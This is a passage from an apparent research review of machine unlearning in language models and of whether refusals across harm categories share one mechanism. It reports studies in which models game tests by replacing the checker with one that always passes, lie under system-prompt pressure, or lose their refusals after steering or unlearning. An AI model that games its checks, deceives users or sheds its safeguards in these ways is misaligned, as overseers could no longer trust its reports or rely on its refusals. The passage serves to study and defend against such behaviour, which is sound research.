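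These tests mix the forget set and the retain set in a prompt, or in training after the unlearning. They don't vary how much the two sets overlapped when the model first learned them.

### Documents that share some of their facts

A developer may have to remove one document's content from a model when other documents contain some of the same facts. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) give the example of a newspaper report on a Tokyo earthquake that Wikipedia also describes. If the newspaper withdraws its article, the model should lose the article's wording and any facts found only in it, but keep the facts about the earthquake that are also in Wikipedia.

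Their benchmark, DUSK, reproduces this situation with 120 invented professors, each described by 20 facts, such as an office number and a favorite theorem. The facts are spread across five documents, each written in a different style, such as an interview or a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and the other 60 are divided equally, so each document has 12 of its own. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on all five documents and then tested nine methods for removing one of them. The table gives the results for five of the methods. Each score measures how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

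| Model | Facts only in the deleted document | Shared facts | Facts only in the other documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 84 | 99 | 89 |
| Retrained without the document | 5 | 98 | 85 |
| Gradient ascent | 24 | 51 | 53 |
| NPO | 43 | 73 | 70 |
| RMU | 55 | 74 | 64 |
| Task vector | 35 | 62 | 69 |
| TAU | 28 | 34 | 51 |

The task vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. TAU first applies gradient ascent to the most memorized passages, then does the same subtraction. All nine methods left much more of the unwanted knowledge than retraining did. They also all fell further below the retrained model on shared facts than on facts found only in the other documents.

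Jeung and colleagues stopped each method once its score in the last column fell below 70, so some damage was guaranteed. Comparing the last two columns is still informative, because both scores come from the same model after the same edit. But 60 of the 72 professors in the deleted document are shared, so the model should still know about five-sixths of the people in the forget set. Much of the extra loss could therefore come from the contents of the forget set, even if the model stored every professor separately.

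### Both kinds of fact in one passage

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, avoided this problem by keeping the facts to retain out of the forget set. They used 862 facts about 100 invented people and tried to remove 100 of the facts from the model. They kept the facts and the forget set the same but varied the text from which the model had originally learned the facts.

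In one version, each fact was a separate training example, such as a sentence saying that Richard Perry is Reid Perry's father. In the second, a passage about Richard Perry mixed this fact with his birthplace, his marriage and his job as an airline pilot. The third version also used passages but gave each fact its own sentence. All three versions trained the model on three paraphrases of each text. The researchers then ran the unlearning methods on newly worded sentences about only the 100 facts to forget.

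They increased the strength of unlearning step by step and plotted how much the model still knew of the facts to keep against how much it still knew of the facts to forget. The area under this curve summarizes the trade-off across all the strengths tested. A value of 0.5 means that both kinds of knowledge disappeared at the same rate, and higher values mean more selective forgetting.

| Original training text | Llama 2 7B, gradient ascent | Llama 2 7B, task vector | Gemma 2 2B, gradient ascent | Gemma 2 2B, task vector |
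|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact per example | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Passages with mixed facts | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Passages with one fact per sentence | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

After training on mixed passages, unlearning was barely selective or not selective at all. Giving each fact its own sentence recovered at least 60% of the lost selectivity in every case, even though the facts still shared a passage, so sharing a document seems to matter less than how closely the text connects the facts. On a second dataset, made from TOFU's invented authors, mixed passages lowered the task vector score from 0.64 to 0.50 but the gradient ascent score only from 0.63 to 0.58.

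This is the strongest evidence among these tests that co-occurrence makes removal harder, because the facts and the forget set are the same in every row. But the wording differs. The passages with one fact per sentence repeat Richard Perry's name, while the mixed passages use "he" and put several facts in one sentence. The separate sentences are therefore more like the ones the researchers used for unlearning and testing, which could have made removal easier. Wu and colleagues suggest that mixed passages lead the model to attach all of a person's facts to the name, but they didn't measure how the model represented the facts.

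### Harmful and legitimate uses of one concept

ConceptGuard, the benchmark by Kale and Harris, is closer to the problem a safety team faces than tests that use invented biographies. It contains 2,583 pairs of harmful and benign examples covering 68 concepts, including cybersecurity, disinformation and social engineering (manipulating people into giving away secrets or access). For social engineering, a harmful example might be a message that tricks an employee into revealing a password, and its benign partner might be training material on how to recognize such messages.

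The harmful answers came from an older model, GPT-3.5, and GPT-5 wrote the benign ones. Kale and Harris fine-tuned four models on both kinds and then tried to remove the harmful answers. An AI judge scored how harmful the model's answers to harmful requests were and how helpful its answers to benign requests were, each from 0 to 1. Separation is helpfulness minus harmfulness, so a model that refuses everything scores about zero. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

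| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Refusal training | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained only on benign answers | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

SimNPO is a simpler variant of NPO, and UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the probability of the unwanted words. Gradient ascent removed most of the harm but also most of the help, while the other three unlearning methods left more of both. Refusal training, which started from the original model and used both benign answers and refusals of harmful requests, did better than all four. Kale and Harris caution that this comparison isn't like for like, because refusal training had extra examples and they didn't test whether the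 harmful knowledge was gone.

The last row shows that a model can learn the legitimate uses of these concepts without the harmful ones, but not that a developer can separate the two once a model has learned both. Separating the two may be easier in larger models. With RMU, separation rose from 0.26 in the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 to 0.53 in the 32-billion-parameter version.

How hard a concept was to separate also depended on the model. "Automation" was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four unlearning methods on the smallest Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four on Llama. Since both models trained on the same pairs, the overlap in the data can't explain this difference.

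ConceptGuard has no comparison in which the harmful and benign examples concern different concepts. Its low separation scores therefore show that current methods struggle with these pairs, but not that the shared concept is the reason. Another limitation, which Kale and Harris acknowledge, is that a model might tell GPT-3.5's harmful answers from GPT-5's benign ones by their style, which would make the test too easy.

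### Difficulty, similarity and amount

Overlapping data often differ from disjoint data in how many times each fact appears in training. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of this repetition separately, without putting several facts in one passage. With one text per fact, Gemma scored 0.57 under gradient ascent. The score fell to 0.52 with three paraphrases of each fact to forget, and rose to 0.69 with three of each fact to keep. The difference between the last two scores, 0.17, is about as large as the effect of mixing facts in one passage.

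A test that changes both overlap and repetition can therefore overstate or understate the effect of overlap. In DUSK, the shared facts appeared in five documents and the others in only one. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that this repetition should have helped the model retain the shared facts, so DUSK may understate the effect of overlap. If the unwanted facts had been repeated instead, removal would have looked harder for a reason unrelated to overlap. Forget set size seems to matter less, at least in ConceptGuard, where a smaller set improved separation only slightly.

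Similarity is harder to separate from co-occurrence. The deleted and retained couches never appear in the same picture, but damage still spread between them because they look alike. Harm categories could have the same problem. Requests for malware and requests for help with network security share much of their vocabulary, even if no request belongs to both categories. A test that compares such a pair with two unrelated subjects would change similarity and co-occurrence together.

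Overlap can also change what counts as successful removal. If the retained data support the same conclusion as the forgotten data, a model retrained on only the retained data will still reach it. Zhao and colleagues' retrained network correctly classified 99.7% of the pictures in their low-memorization set, although it had not been trained on them. By their standard, an unlearned network should do equally well. To make the network fail on those pictures, a developer would have to damage what it had learned from the others. Developers often want a model to fail on questions about hazardous knowledge, so overlap may make their task harder even with a method that reproduces retraining perfectly.

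None of these studies changes only the overlap inside a model. Zhao and colleagues measured that overlap but compared different pictures. Wu and colleagues kept the facts the same but changed the text, and they didn't measure the overlap. A study that kept all the data fixed and changed the model or the removal method would rule out differences in repetition, similarity and memorization between forget sets.

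## Unlearning experiments that change the model or the method and keep the data fixed

Wybitul and colleagues adapted a training method called selective gradient masking to train six models on the same text that separated one subject from the rest to different degrees. Other groups kept the model the same and changed the unlearning method.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025) developed selective gradient masking, which gathers knowledge of one subject in a small part of a network so that a developer can delete that part. In their main test, they trained a 254-million-parameter language model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Each of the model's 16 layers has 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 4,096 hidden units, which process each token separately. The researchers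 reserved one head and 64 hidden units in every layer for biology.

Each training step has a forward pass, in which the network predicts the next token, and a backward pass, which computes a gradient showing how to change each weight to improve the prediction. The treatment depends on the article:

- For biology articles, the forward pass is normal, but the researchers set the gradients of all unreserved weights to zero. Only the reserved weights learn from these articles.
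- For a random tenth of the other articles, they set the reserved weights to zero during the forward pass, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- For the remaining articles, they train the whole network normally.

After training, they delete the reserved weights by setting them to zero for good.

The labels don't have to be complete. If an article labeled as medicine contains a passage about cells, training on it can update the whole network. But the reserved weights already help to predict biology, so the passage tends to activate them and mostly changes them, an effect called absorption. Shilov and colleagues tested this in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish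 only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount.

Masking still damaged knowledge of subjects close to biology. Shilov and colleagues measured the damage by how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same performance. By this measure, the damage was 5% for general knowledge but 38% for medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Filtering out only the biology articles before training reduced the damage to these related subjects to 7%, but it also removed slightly less biology knowledge. Filtering out articles on the related subjects as well raised the damage to 67%.

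### Six models with graded separation

Wybitul and colleagues used masking to control overlap, not to remove biology, so they left the reserved weights in place. They trained six models on the same Wikipedia articles, with masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps and normal training before that.

Before any unlearning, the researchers compared the models' final-layer activations on biology articles with those on other articles. They used Zhao and colleagues' entanglement score and two other measures of the distance between groups of points. By all three measures, more masking produced more separation. Most of the change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the models are closer to two clusters than to an evenly spaced series. As a control, the researchers measured the separation between the related subjects and the remaining articles, which masking had treated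 alike. That separation grew only a quarter to a third as much.

They then applied three unlearning methods to every model. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology articles, especially on tokens the model predicts confidently, while also training on the retained articles. Weight divergence regularization trains on the retained articles while pushing the weights away from their original values. It doesn't use the biology articles. RMU disrupts the model's activations on biology text. They ran four to six settings of each method five times each and plotted the trade-off frontier for each model.

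The table compares the models at the point where their loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about a third.

| Method | Damage to retained articles, most separated models against the unmasked one | Damage to related subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order |
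| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times lower, overlapping error bars | Same order, overlapping error bars |

This is the most direct evidence so far that overlap inside a model makes removal harder, because the articles and unlearning methods were the same for every model.

The models' results did not follow their measured separation exactly. Under RMU, the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated ones, although its measured separation was among the lowest. RMU did very little damage to any model, so small variations could have changed the order. The error bars also understate the uncertainty, because the five runs repeated the unlearning but not the original training, and there was only one model at each level of masking.

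### Other effects of masking

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed more than the overlap. It probably also changed where the model stores its knowledge of biology, since the method is designed to concentrate knowledge in a few weights. This concentration might make unlearning easier, even if separating the activations makes no difference.

Another possible explanation is that the masked models knew less biology to begin with. Shilov and colleagues found that a model with the same number of reserved heads and units, trained with masking throughout, learned biology poorly even before they deleted anything. An ordinary model could have matched it with 85% less computation. If the same happened here, the most separated models had less to forget. Wybitul and colleagues measured each model's rise in loss from its own starting point, so a rise of 0.4 may not mean the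 same amount of forgetting in every model.

A looser form of masking could provide a cleaner test. Shilov and colleagues reserved 256 hidden units per layer and let biology articles update some of the shared weights. This reduced the shortfall in biology from 85% to 30%, and deleting the reserved weights still removed most of the model's knowledge of biology.

Wybitul and colleagues' models are also tiny by current standards. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026) trained models of up to 5 billion parameters with a related method called GRAM, which gives each sensitive subject its own removable module. At every size they tested, removing a module had nearly the same effect as training without that subject's data. This suggests that training can separate subjects in larger models too, but they didn't test whether the separation makes later unlearning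 easier. Anthropic, which took part in the research, calls the results preliminary and has not used GRAM in a production model.

### Separating a behavior during training

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Reward hacking is closer to deception than biology is, because deception is a tendency rather than knowledge.

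Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model also returned the test that checked its answer, so it could earn full reward by replacing that test with one that always passes. The researchers added two sets of new units, one to keep and one to delete later. Training on attempts that a monitor flagged as cheating updated only the units to be deleted, while training on all other attempts updated both sets. The monitor caught replaced tests but missed other tricks, such as removing the rule that each number may be used only once.

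Before the deletion, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts. Afterward, it almost never cheated in any way, and it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When the researchers added and deleted the same units but let every attempt update both sets, the model solved about as many problems but cheated in roughly 22% of attempts. Giving flagged attempts a lower reward stopped the model from replacing the test, but it then removed the rule about reusing numbers in about 26% of attempts.

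The data were not strictly fixed, because each model learned from its own attempts. But the comparison suggests that steering a behavior into separate weights during training makes it easier to remove, even when the same task teaches a useful skill.

In one of Ward and colleagues' smaller experiments, the wanted and unwanted behavior appeared in the same sentence. A model received a reward for answering simple questions and a bonus for using words such as "actually", so "A banana is actually yellow" was both correct and an example of cheating. The method suppressed the unwanted words, including one that the monitor never flagged, partly by penalizing flagged answers from the version of the model without the extra units. However, everything the model learns from a flagged answer, including the color of a banana, goes into the units to be deleted. The model keeps that knowledge only if it also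 learns it from unflagged answers. If an unwanted behavior appeared in every useful answer, this method would remove the useful skill too.

### Forgetting first and repairing the neighbors afterward

Most developers start with an already trained model. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) designed an unlearning method for such models in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*. They divide the retain set into adjacent examples, which resemble the forget set, and remote examples, which don't.

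In the first stage, the method raises the loss on the forget set while holding the loss on the remote examples at its original value. It leaves the adjacent examples undefended, because their gradients conflict with forgetting. In the second stage, it repairs the adjacent examples with the update

θ ← θ − η (g − Proj_V g)

where θ is the list of weights, η is the step size and g is the gradient of the loss on the adjacent examples. V is the space spanned by the gradients of the forget loss and the remote loss, and Proj_V g is the part of g that lies in it. Subtracting this part makes the update orthogonal to both gradients, so a small step improves the adjacent examples and leaves the other two losses almost unchanged.

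A network can relearn a forgotten picture even if the average forget loss stays constant. Suppose two forgotten pictures each have a loss of 5. If their losses change to 0.1 and 9.9, the average is still 5, but the network recognizes the first picture again. Cheng and colleagues therefore sort the losses on the forget set and compare them, rank by rank, with the sorted losses from the end of the first stage. They add the average squared difference, which is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, to the forget loss before computing its gradient. In this example, the squared distance is about 24, so the method would penalize the change.

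They tested the method on a network that sorts the pictures in CIFAR-100 into 20 broad groups. They wanted it to stop labeling aquarium fish as fish but to keep labeling four other kinds, such as sharks, as fish. The table shows accuracy on new pictures. SCRUB and SalUn are the methods from Zhao and colleagues' tests, and DELETE is designed to remove whole classes.

| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Other groups |
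|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Gradient ascent | 56% | 59% | 81% |
| SCRUB | 7% | 55% | 75% |
| SalUn | 3% | 35% | 72% |
| DELETE | 1% | 3% | 82% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2% | 78% | 81% |

DELETE, SalUn and the new method all made the model forget aquarium fish almost completely, but its accuracy on the other fish ranged from 3% to 78%. Because the model and data were the same each time, most of the loss of accuracy on the other fish was avoidable. The new method did not entirely remove the trade-off between forgetting aquarium fish and preserving the other fish. Without its Wasserstein term, accuracy on the other fish was 87%, but the model still classified 14% of aquarium fish correctly.

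Cheng and colleagues aimed to make the model fail on the forget set. This goal is stricter than matching a network retrained without those pictures, because the retrained network still labeled 38% of them as fish.

In another test, on a real harm category, they trained a text classifier on data that labeled every sentence about LGBTQ people as normal, including the toxic ones, and then tried to remove the effect of the wrong labels. The classifier should then flag toxic sentences about this group but still accept harmless ones. On new text, the share of toxic sentences it accepted fell from 78% to 14%, and the share of harmless ones fell from 95% to 86%. With SalUn, it accepted slightly fewer toxic sentences, 12%, but only 58% of harmless ones.

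Retraining without the mislabeled sentences did better still. On the training data, the retrained classifier accepted 9% of the toxic sentences and 94% of the harmless ones, compared with 12% and 89% for the new method. The two kinds of sentence are therefore easier to separate than the unlearning results alone suggest.

How much the new method helped depended on the network. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the fish test with a vision transformer, a different type of image network, SCRUB reduced accuracy on aquarium fish to 3% and accuracy on the other fish only from 92% to 90%. The new method did no better on the other fish. SCRUB had done far more damage in the original network with the same pictures. The two networks differ in many ways, so this doesn't isolate the effect of overlap, but it shows that the damage depends on the combination of model and method.

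### Removing common components from the update

A developer can try to prevent damage by changing the update itself, rather than repairing the damage afterward. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) introduced disruption masking, which changes a weight only if the unlearning and retain-set gradients have the same sign. Each permitted change therefore also reduces the retain loss, at least for small steps. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* reports that the full method, which also simulates an attacker relearning the material, outperformed the previous best method by 40%.

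Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that filtering individual weights fails to prevent much of the damage to other knowledge. In a small language model, they found that the update for forgetting that Paris is the capital of France had a cosine similarity of 0.84 to the update for forgetting that Madrid is the capital of Spain, so removing one fact would also damage the other.

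The reason is visible in how training computes an update. For one token, the update to a layer's weight matrix is the product of the incoming activation a and the gradient g at the layer's output. For two facts, the similarity of the updates is

cos(update₁, update₂) = cos(a₁, a₂) × cos(g₁, g₂)

If the activations have a cosine of 0.95 and the gradients 0.88, the updates have a cosine of 0.84. Both sentences involve the idea of a capital and have the same grammar, so a large part of each activation has nothing to do with France. Removing this shared part would make the updates much less similar. If it lowered the cosine of the activations to 0.1, the cosine of the updates would fall to 0.09, with the gradients still at 0.88.

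CIR removes the shared part in four steps:

1. Run the model on the forget set and record the activations entering each selected layer and the gradients at its output.
2. Find the average activation and the directions in which the activations vary most, known as principal components, and do the same for the gradients.
3. Subtract the parts of each activation and gradient that lie along the average and the leading components. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients.
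4. Compute the weight update from what remains, and find new components after each pass through the data.

Researchers tested CIR, an unlearning method, by removing facts about biological weapons and hacking from Llama 3.1 8B. After unlearning, they fine-tuned the model on 80% of the facts and measured its accuracy on the other 20%, to see whether related material would bring the knowledge back. CIR lowered accuracy after this fine-tuning 80 times as much as the best competing method on biology and 30 times as much on hacking.

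These ratios should be read with caution because the study doesn't compare removal at equal damage. Sondej and Yang stopped CIR when the model's loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%, but allowed the other methods a rise of 3%. With a limit of 0.1%, the other methods reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point. The looser limit favored them on removal, so it doesn't undermine CIR's lead. Ratios are also unstable when the competing method has almost no effect. The conference abstract of *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* gives a factor of 30 for biology and only 6 for hacking.

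CIR may not work for deception. It treats whatever is common in the data as irrelevant, which is reasonable when the target is a rare fact about a virus. Sondej and Yang point out that representations behind tendencies such as deceptiveness are often common across training texts, so CIR could protect what the developer wants to remove. In a discussion of *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, one of the researchers describes an early attempt to remove a tendency to make threats. The attempt did less damage than the baseline, but fine-tuning still brought the tendency back.

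### Removing deception without removing attention to context

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, tried to remove deception directly from two 32-billion-parameter models. They looked for questions that a model answered correctly when asked neutrally but falsely under pressure, such as a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) that told it to agree with the user. They wanted to remove the link between the pressure and the false answer while preserving the model's knowledge.

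NPO, which makes the false answers less likely, left much of the deception in place. Training the models to give their neutral answers under pressure removed almost all of it, but also taught them to ignore the system prompt. They stopped following harmless instructions and no longer kept secrets when asked to. Deception and these useful behaviors both depend on reading the system prompt, so an edit that weakens this ability damages all of them.

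Tang and Khanna's method, PACT, trains the model to acknowledge the pressure in its reasoning and then answer honestly. It also trains on harmless uses of the system prompt. PACT reduced deception from 50–67% to 1–2.5% and left the use of system prompts at its original level. On a combined score for removal and preservation, where 1 is best, it reached 0.94 on one model and 0.86 on the other, while the alternatives reached at most 0.77 and 0.60. The extra training examples account for part of the improvement, but neither they nor the new reasoning was enough alone. The removal was easy to reverse, since ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive answers could restore most of the deception.

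### How much depends on the model and how much on the method

In Wybitul and colleagues' experiment, separating biology from other subjects reduced the damage by a factor of up to four. Changing the method made a larger difference, with RMU doing about a hundredth as much damage to retained articles as weight divergence regularization. But a method that does little damage can also leave the removed knowledge easy to restore. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, a model treated with RMU recovered its biology knowledge after fine-tuning on 13 million tokens of biology text, while a model with its reserved weights deleted needed 92 million. A fair comparison of methods would therefore have to hold constant both the amount of forgetting and its resistance to fine-tuning.

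Better methods also require the developer to know more about the categories. Selective gradient masking works even when some labels are missing, but the developer has to choose the category before training the model. CIR requires short statements that contain little besides the unwanted facts. PACT requires matched answers with and without pressure, and examples of the legitimate behavior that relies on the same instructions.

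Cheng and colleagues' method needs examples of the neighbors. After the first stage, which protected only remote pictures, the network still recognized the other groups but almost none of the remaining fish. The list of neighbors can be rough, though. When the researchers wrongly classed 20% of the neighboring pictures as remote, accuracy on the other fish fell by only about one point. Choosing the neighbors automatically, by the similarity of the network's activations, worked about as well as using the known groups. For a category with no close neighbors, a developer could use almost any ordinary data as the retain set, but to remove false claims from coding reports, the developer would need to include accurate reports about similar work.

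## Whether refusals of different harm categories share one mechanism

A chatbot learns to refuse weapons requests and self-harm requests in much the same way, so both kinds of refusal could depend on one mechanism inside the model. That would make it harder for a developer to relax only one rule, for example to let a medical chatbot give advice that a general assistant might decline to give. The unwanted behavior in this case is a refusal, and removing it could also remove refusals in other categories.

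### The single-direction claim

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported that one direction governs refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the direction from a model's activations stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made the model refuse harmless ones.

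The study treated harmful requests as one class, so it didn't test whether categories such as hate speech and crime also have separate directions. An average over many kinds of harmful request mostly captures what they have in common. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* describes a different search method that found several independent directions, and cone-shaped sets of directions, that control refusal. It also reports that two directions at right angles can still affect each other when researchers steer with them.

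### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six kinds concern harm or policy: hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice and two general sets of unsafe requests. Four others concern requests that the model can't fulfill, that treat it as a person, that are incomplete or that have no definite answer. The eleventh kind is meant to capture refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

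For each kind of refusal, the researchers compared the model's average activation on requests it should refuse with its average on harmless requests. The table shows the cosine similarity between some of the resulting directions in Gemma 2 9B.

| Kinds of refusal | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and crimes | 0.92 |
| Hate speech and inappropriate topics | 0.86 |
| Crimes and unqualified advice | 0.80 |
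| Crimes and incomplete requests | 0.40 |
| False refusals and incomplete requests | −0.06 |

Joad and colleagues give 0.4 to 0.6 as the typical range of cosines between directions across all 11 kinds. But the average is 0.77 among the six kinds that concern harm or policy, and 0.47 between those six and the four that concern unclear or impossible requests. The categories listed separately in a safety rulebook thus have much more similar directions than the typical range suggests. They still aren't identical, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the directions for hate speech and crimes, because estimating a category's direction again from new samples usually gave a cosine of 0.97 or higher with the first estimate.

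Most of the directions are measured from the same harmless requests, which makes them similar even without a shared refusal mechanism. If the average activations for hate speech, crimes and harmless requests are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the directions from the harmless average to the other two have a cosine of 0.5. A cosine near 0.5 is therefore weak evidence for either shared or separate mechanisms. At a cosine of 0.92, if the averages for hate speech and crimes are equally far from the harmless average, they are only about 0.4 times as far from each other as from it.

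The datasets' wording probably matters too. The two general sets of unsafe requests come from different datasets, and their directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.66. The hate speech and crime requests come from the same dataset. Topic differences are a less likely explanation, because each kind of refusal covered many topics, and politics and law appeared in all 11 kinds.

### Adding and removing the directions

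Steering strongly along any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones, up from 50% of each in the test set. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. Results were similar in the other two models, except that the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect in Qwen.

The directions mainly changed how the model refused. It stressed that it was an AI when steered along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, and it raised moral objections when steered along the direction for crimes.

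A simple sum shows how distinct directions can have the same effect. Suppose the direction for category i is

r_i = s + u_i

where s is a part that all categories share and u_i is specific to one category. If these parts are all at right angles and the specific parts are equally long, the cosine between two categories is

|s|² / (|s|² + |u|²)

where |u| is the length of a specific part. At a cosine of 0.5, the shared and specific parts are equally long. At 0.92, the shared part is about 3.4 times as long. Adding either direction adds s, so if s triggers refusal, both directions will.

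The steering results are weaker evidence of a single mechanism than they look. When a model refuses almost every request, its refusal rate can't differ much between directions. But at an intermediate steering strength, Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of harmless requests, depending on the direction. The study also reports only one refusal rate for all harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether the hate speech direction increased refusals of hate speech more than refusals of crimes.

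Removing the directions gave less uniform results. In Gemma, removing any one of ten directions stopped at most 4% of refusals, which Joad and colleagues interpret as poor transfer between categories. But the test requests came from all 11 kinds, including hate speech, and removing the hate speech direction stopped only one of 227 refusals. That removal hardly affected refusals of hate speech either, so the result isn't evidence that removal is selective. In Qwen, removing some single-category directions did suppress many refusals of other kinds.

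Removing a direction estimated from general safety refusals had a much broader effect. In Gemma, it eliminated most refusals in the harm and policy categories, but the model still declined 34% to 45% of the unclear or impossible requests. This suggests that the harm categories share a large component of refusal, and that other kinds of refusal also depend on something outside that component.

### A shared core with specific features

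Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for this shared component. For each kind of refusal, they listed the 1,000 units with the largest increase in how often they fired on refused harmful requests compared with answered harmless ones. Any two lists shared at least 73% of their units. The lists for hate speech and crimes shared 91% to 96%, depending on where in the model the researchers looked.

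They conclude that all 11 kinds of refusal share a core of features, and that other features are specific to one or a few kinds, such as harassment or instructions for crimes. On this account, steering along any refusal direction activates the core, while the specific features affect the wording. Strengthening a few of the top units for each kind also increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Strengthening random groups of units had a much weaker effect.

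The size of the core is uncertain. The paper puts it at about 880 of the 1,000 units, but its tables include pairs of lists with only 731 units in common, so all 11 lists can share at most 731. Lists this long may also include many units with little connection to refusal, which would inflate the overlap. A shared unit doesn't always have one obvious meaning, either. The language model used to label the units linked one of them to hateful and defamatory messages in the combined data but to unsupported media formats in another dataset.

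### Harmful requests and questions about the model

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) found more separation between just two kinds of refusal. They compared how Gemma 2 9B refuses harmful requests with how it refuses questions about itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" The two directions had a cosine of 0.25, an angle of about 75 degrees. The researchers could still separate the two kinds of request when they compared them directly instead of comparing each with harmless requests.

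They then turned down the autoencoder units most closely tied to each kind of refusal. Turning down the units for harmful content cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Turning down the units for questions about the model cut refusals of those questions from 100% to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%.

In the second result, the model disclosed hardly more than before, because an AI judge found that most of the lost refusals had become evasive answers. The separation between the two kinds of refusal also depended on where the researchers intervened. Late in the network, turning down the units for harmful content weakened both.

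Adding the harmful-content direction to questions about the model changed the wording of its responses but rarely whether it refused. The frequency of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.2 for a random direction of the same size. The reverse intervention had a much smaller effect.

Khindkar and Povarova used only 10 requests of each kind to find the directions and 10 to 20 to test most of the effects. Questions about a system prompt are also not a harm category, so the 75-degree angle is more comparable to the low cosines that Joad and colleagues found between harm refusals and other refusals than to the cosine of 0.92 between hate speech and crimes.

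### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

A model could recognize different harms separately and still use one mechanism to refuse them. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that steering models along a harmfulness direction made them treat harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along a refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing their judgment of harm. The paper also reports that harmfulness directions may vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent.

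Information about the category is still available when the model decides whether to refuse. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a classifier that identifies ten overlapping harm categories from the same internal state used to compute a refusal score. Depending on the category, it ranked a random request in the category above a random one outside it 89% to 97% of the time. But a classifier that used activations from the start of the network averaged 90%, so much of this information may come directly from the wording of the request. The model also might not use the information when it refuses.

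Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested what refusal depends on in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 by swapping parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests. Swapping a single harm direction affected refusal about as much as swapping a larger set of directions that represent moral content, although the larger set had more influence on the model's moral judgments. These results fit a general harm signal that triggers refusal across categories, but about three-quarters of the influence on refusal came from outside the moral directions. In Llama, refusal depended on broader moral content, and the results for Qwen were inconclusive.

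The refusal direction in OLMo 3 also formed mostly during the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Its cosine similarity with the closest direction from before that training was only 0.16. This fits the idea that refusal training links the categories it covers.

If signals for different kinds of harm feed into one refusal mechanism, weakening that mechanism would affect refusals in every category. Changing how the model recognizes cybersecurity requests, however, could affect only those requests.

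### Relaxing refusals in one category

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, measured this kind of collateral damage by using unlearning to reduce refusals in one category and then testing refusals in seven. The target was cybersecurity in one experiment and a broad category called safety in the other. The table shows the percentage of test requests that Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, refused.

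| Test category | Before | After cybersecurity change | After safety change | Safety change with other categories in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 |
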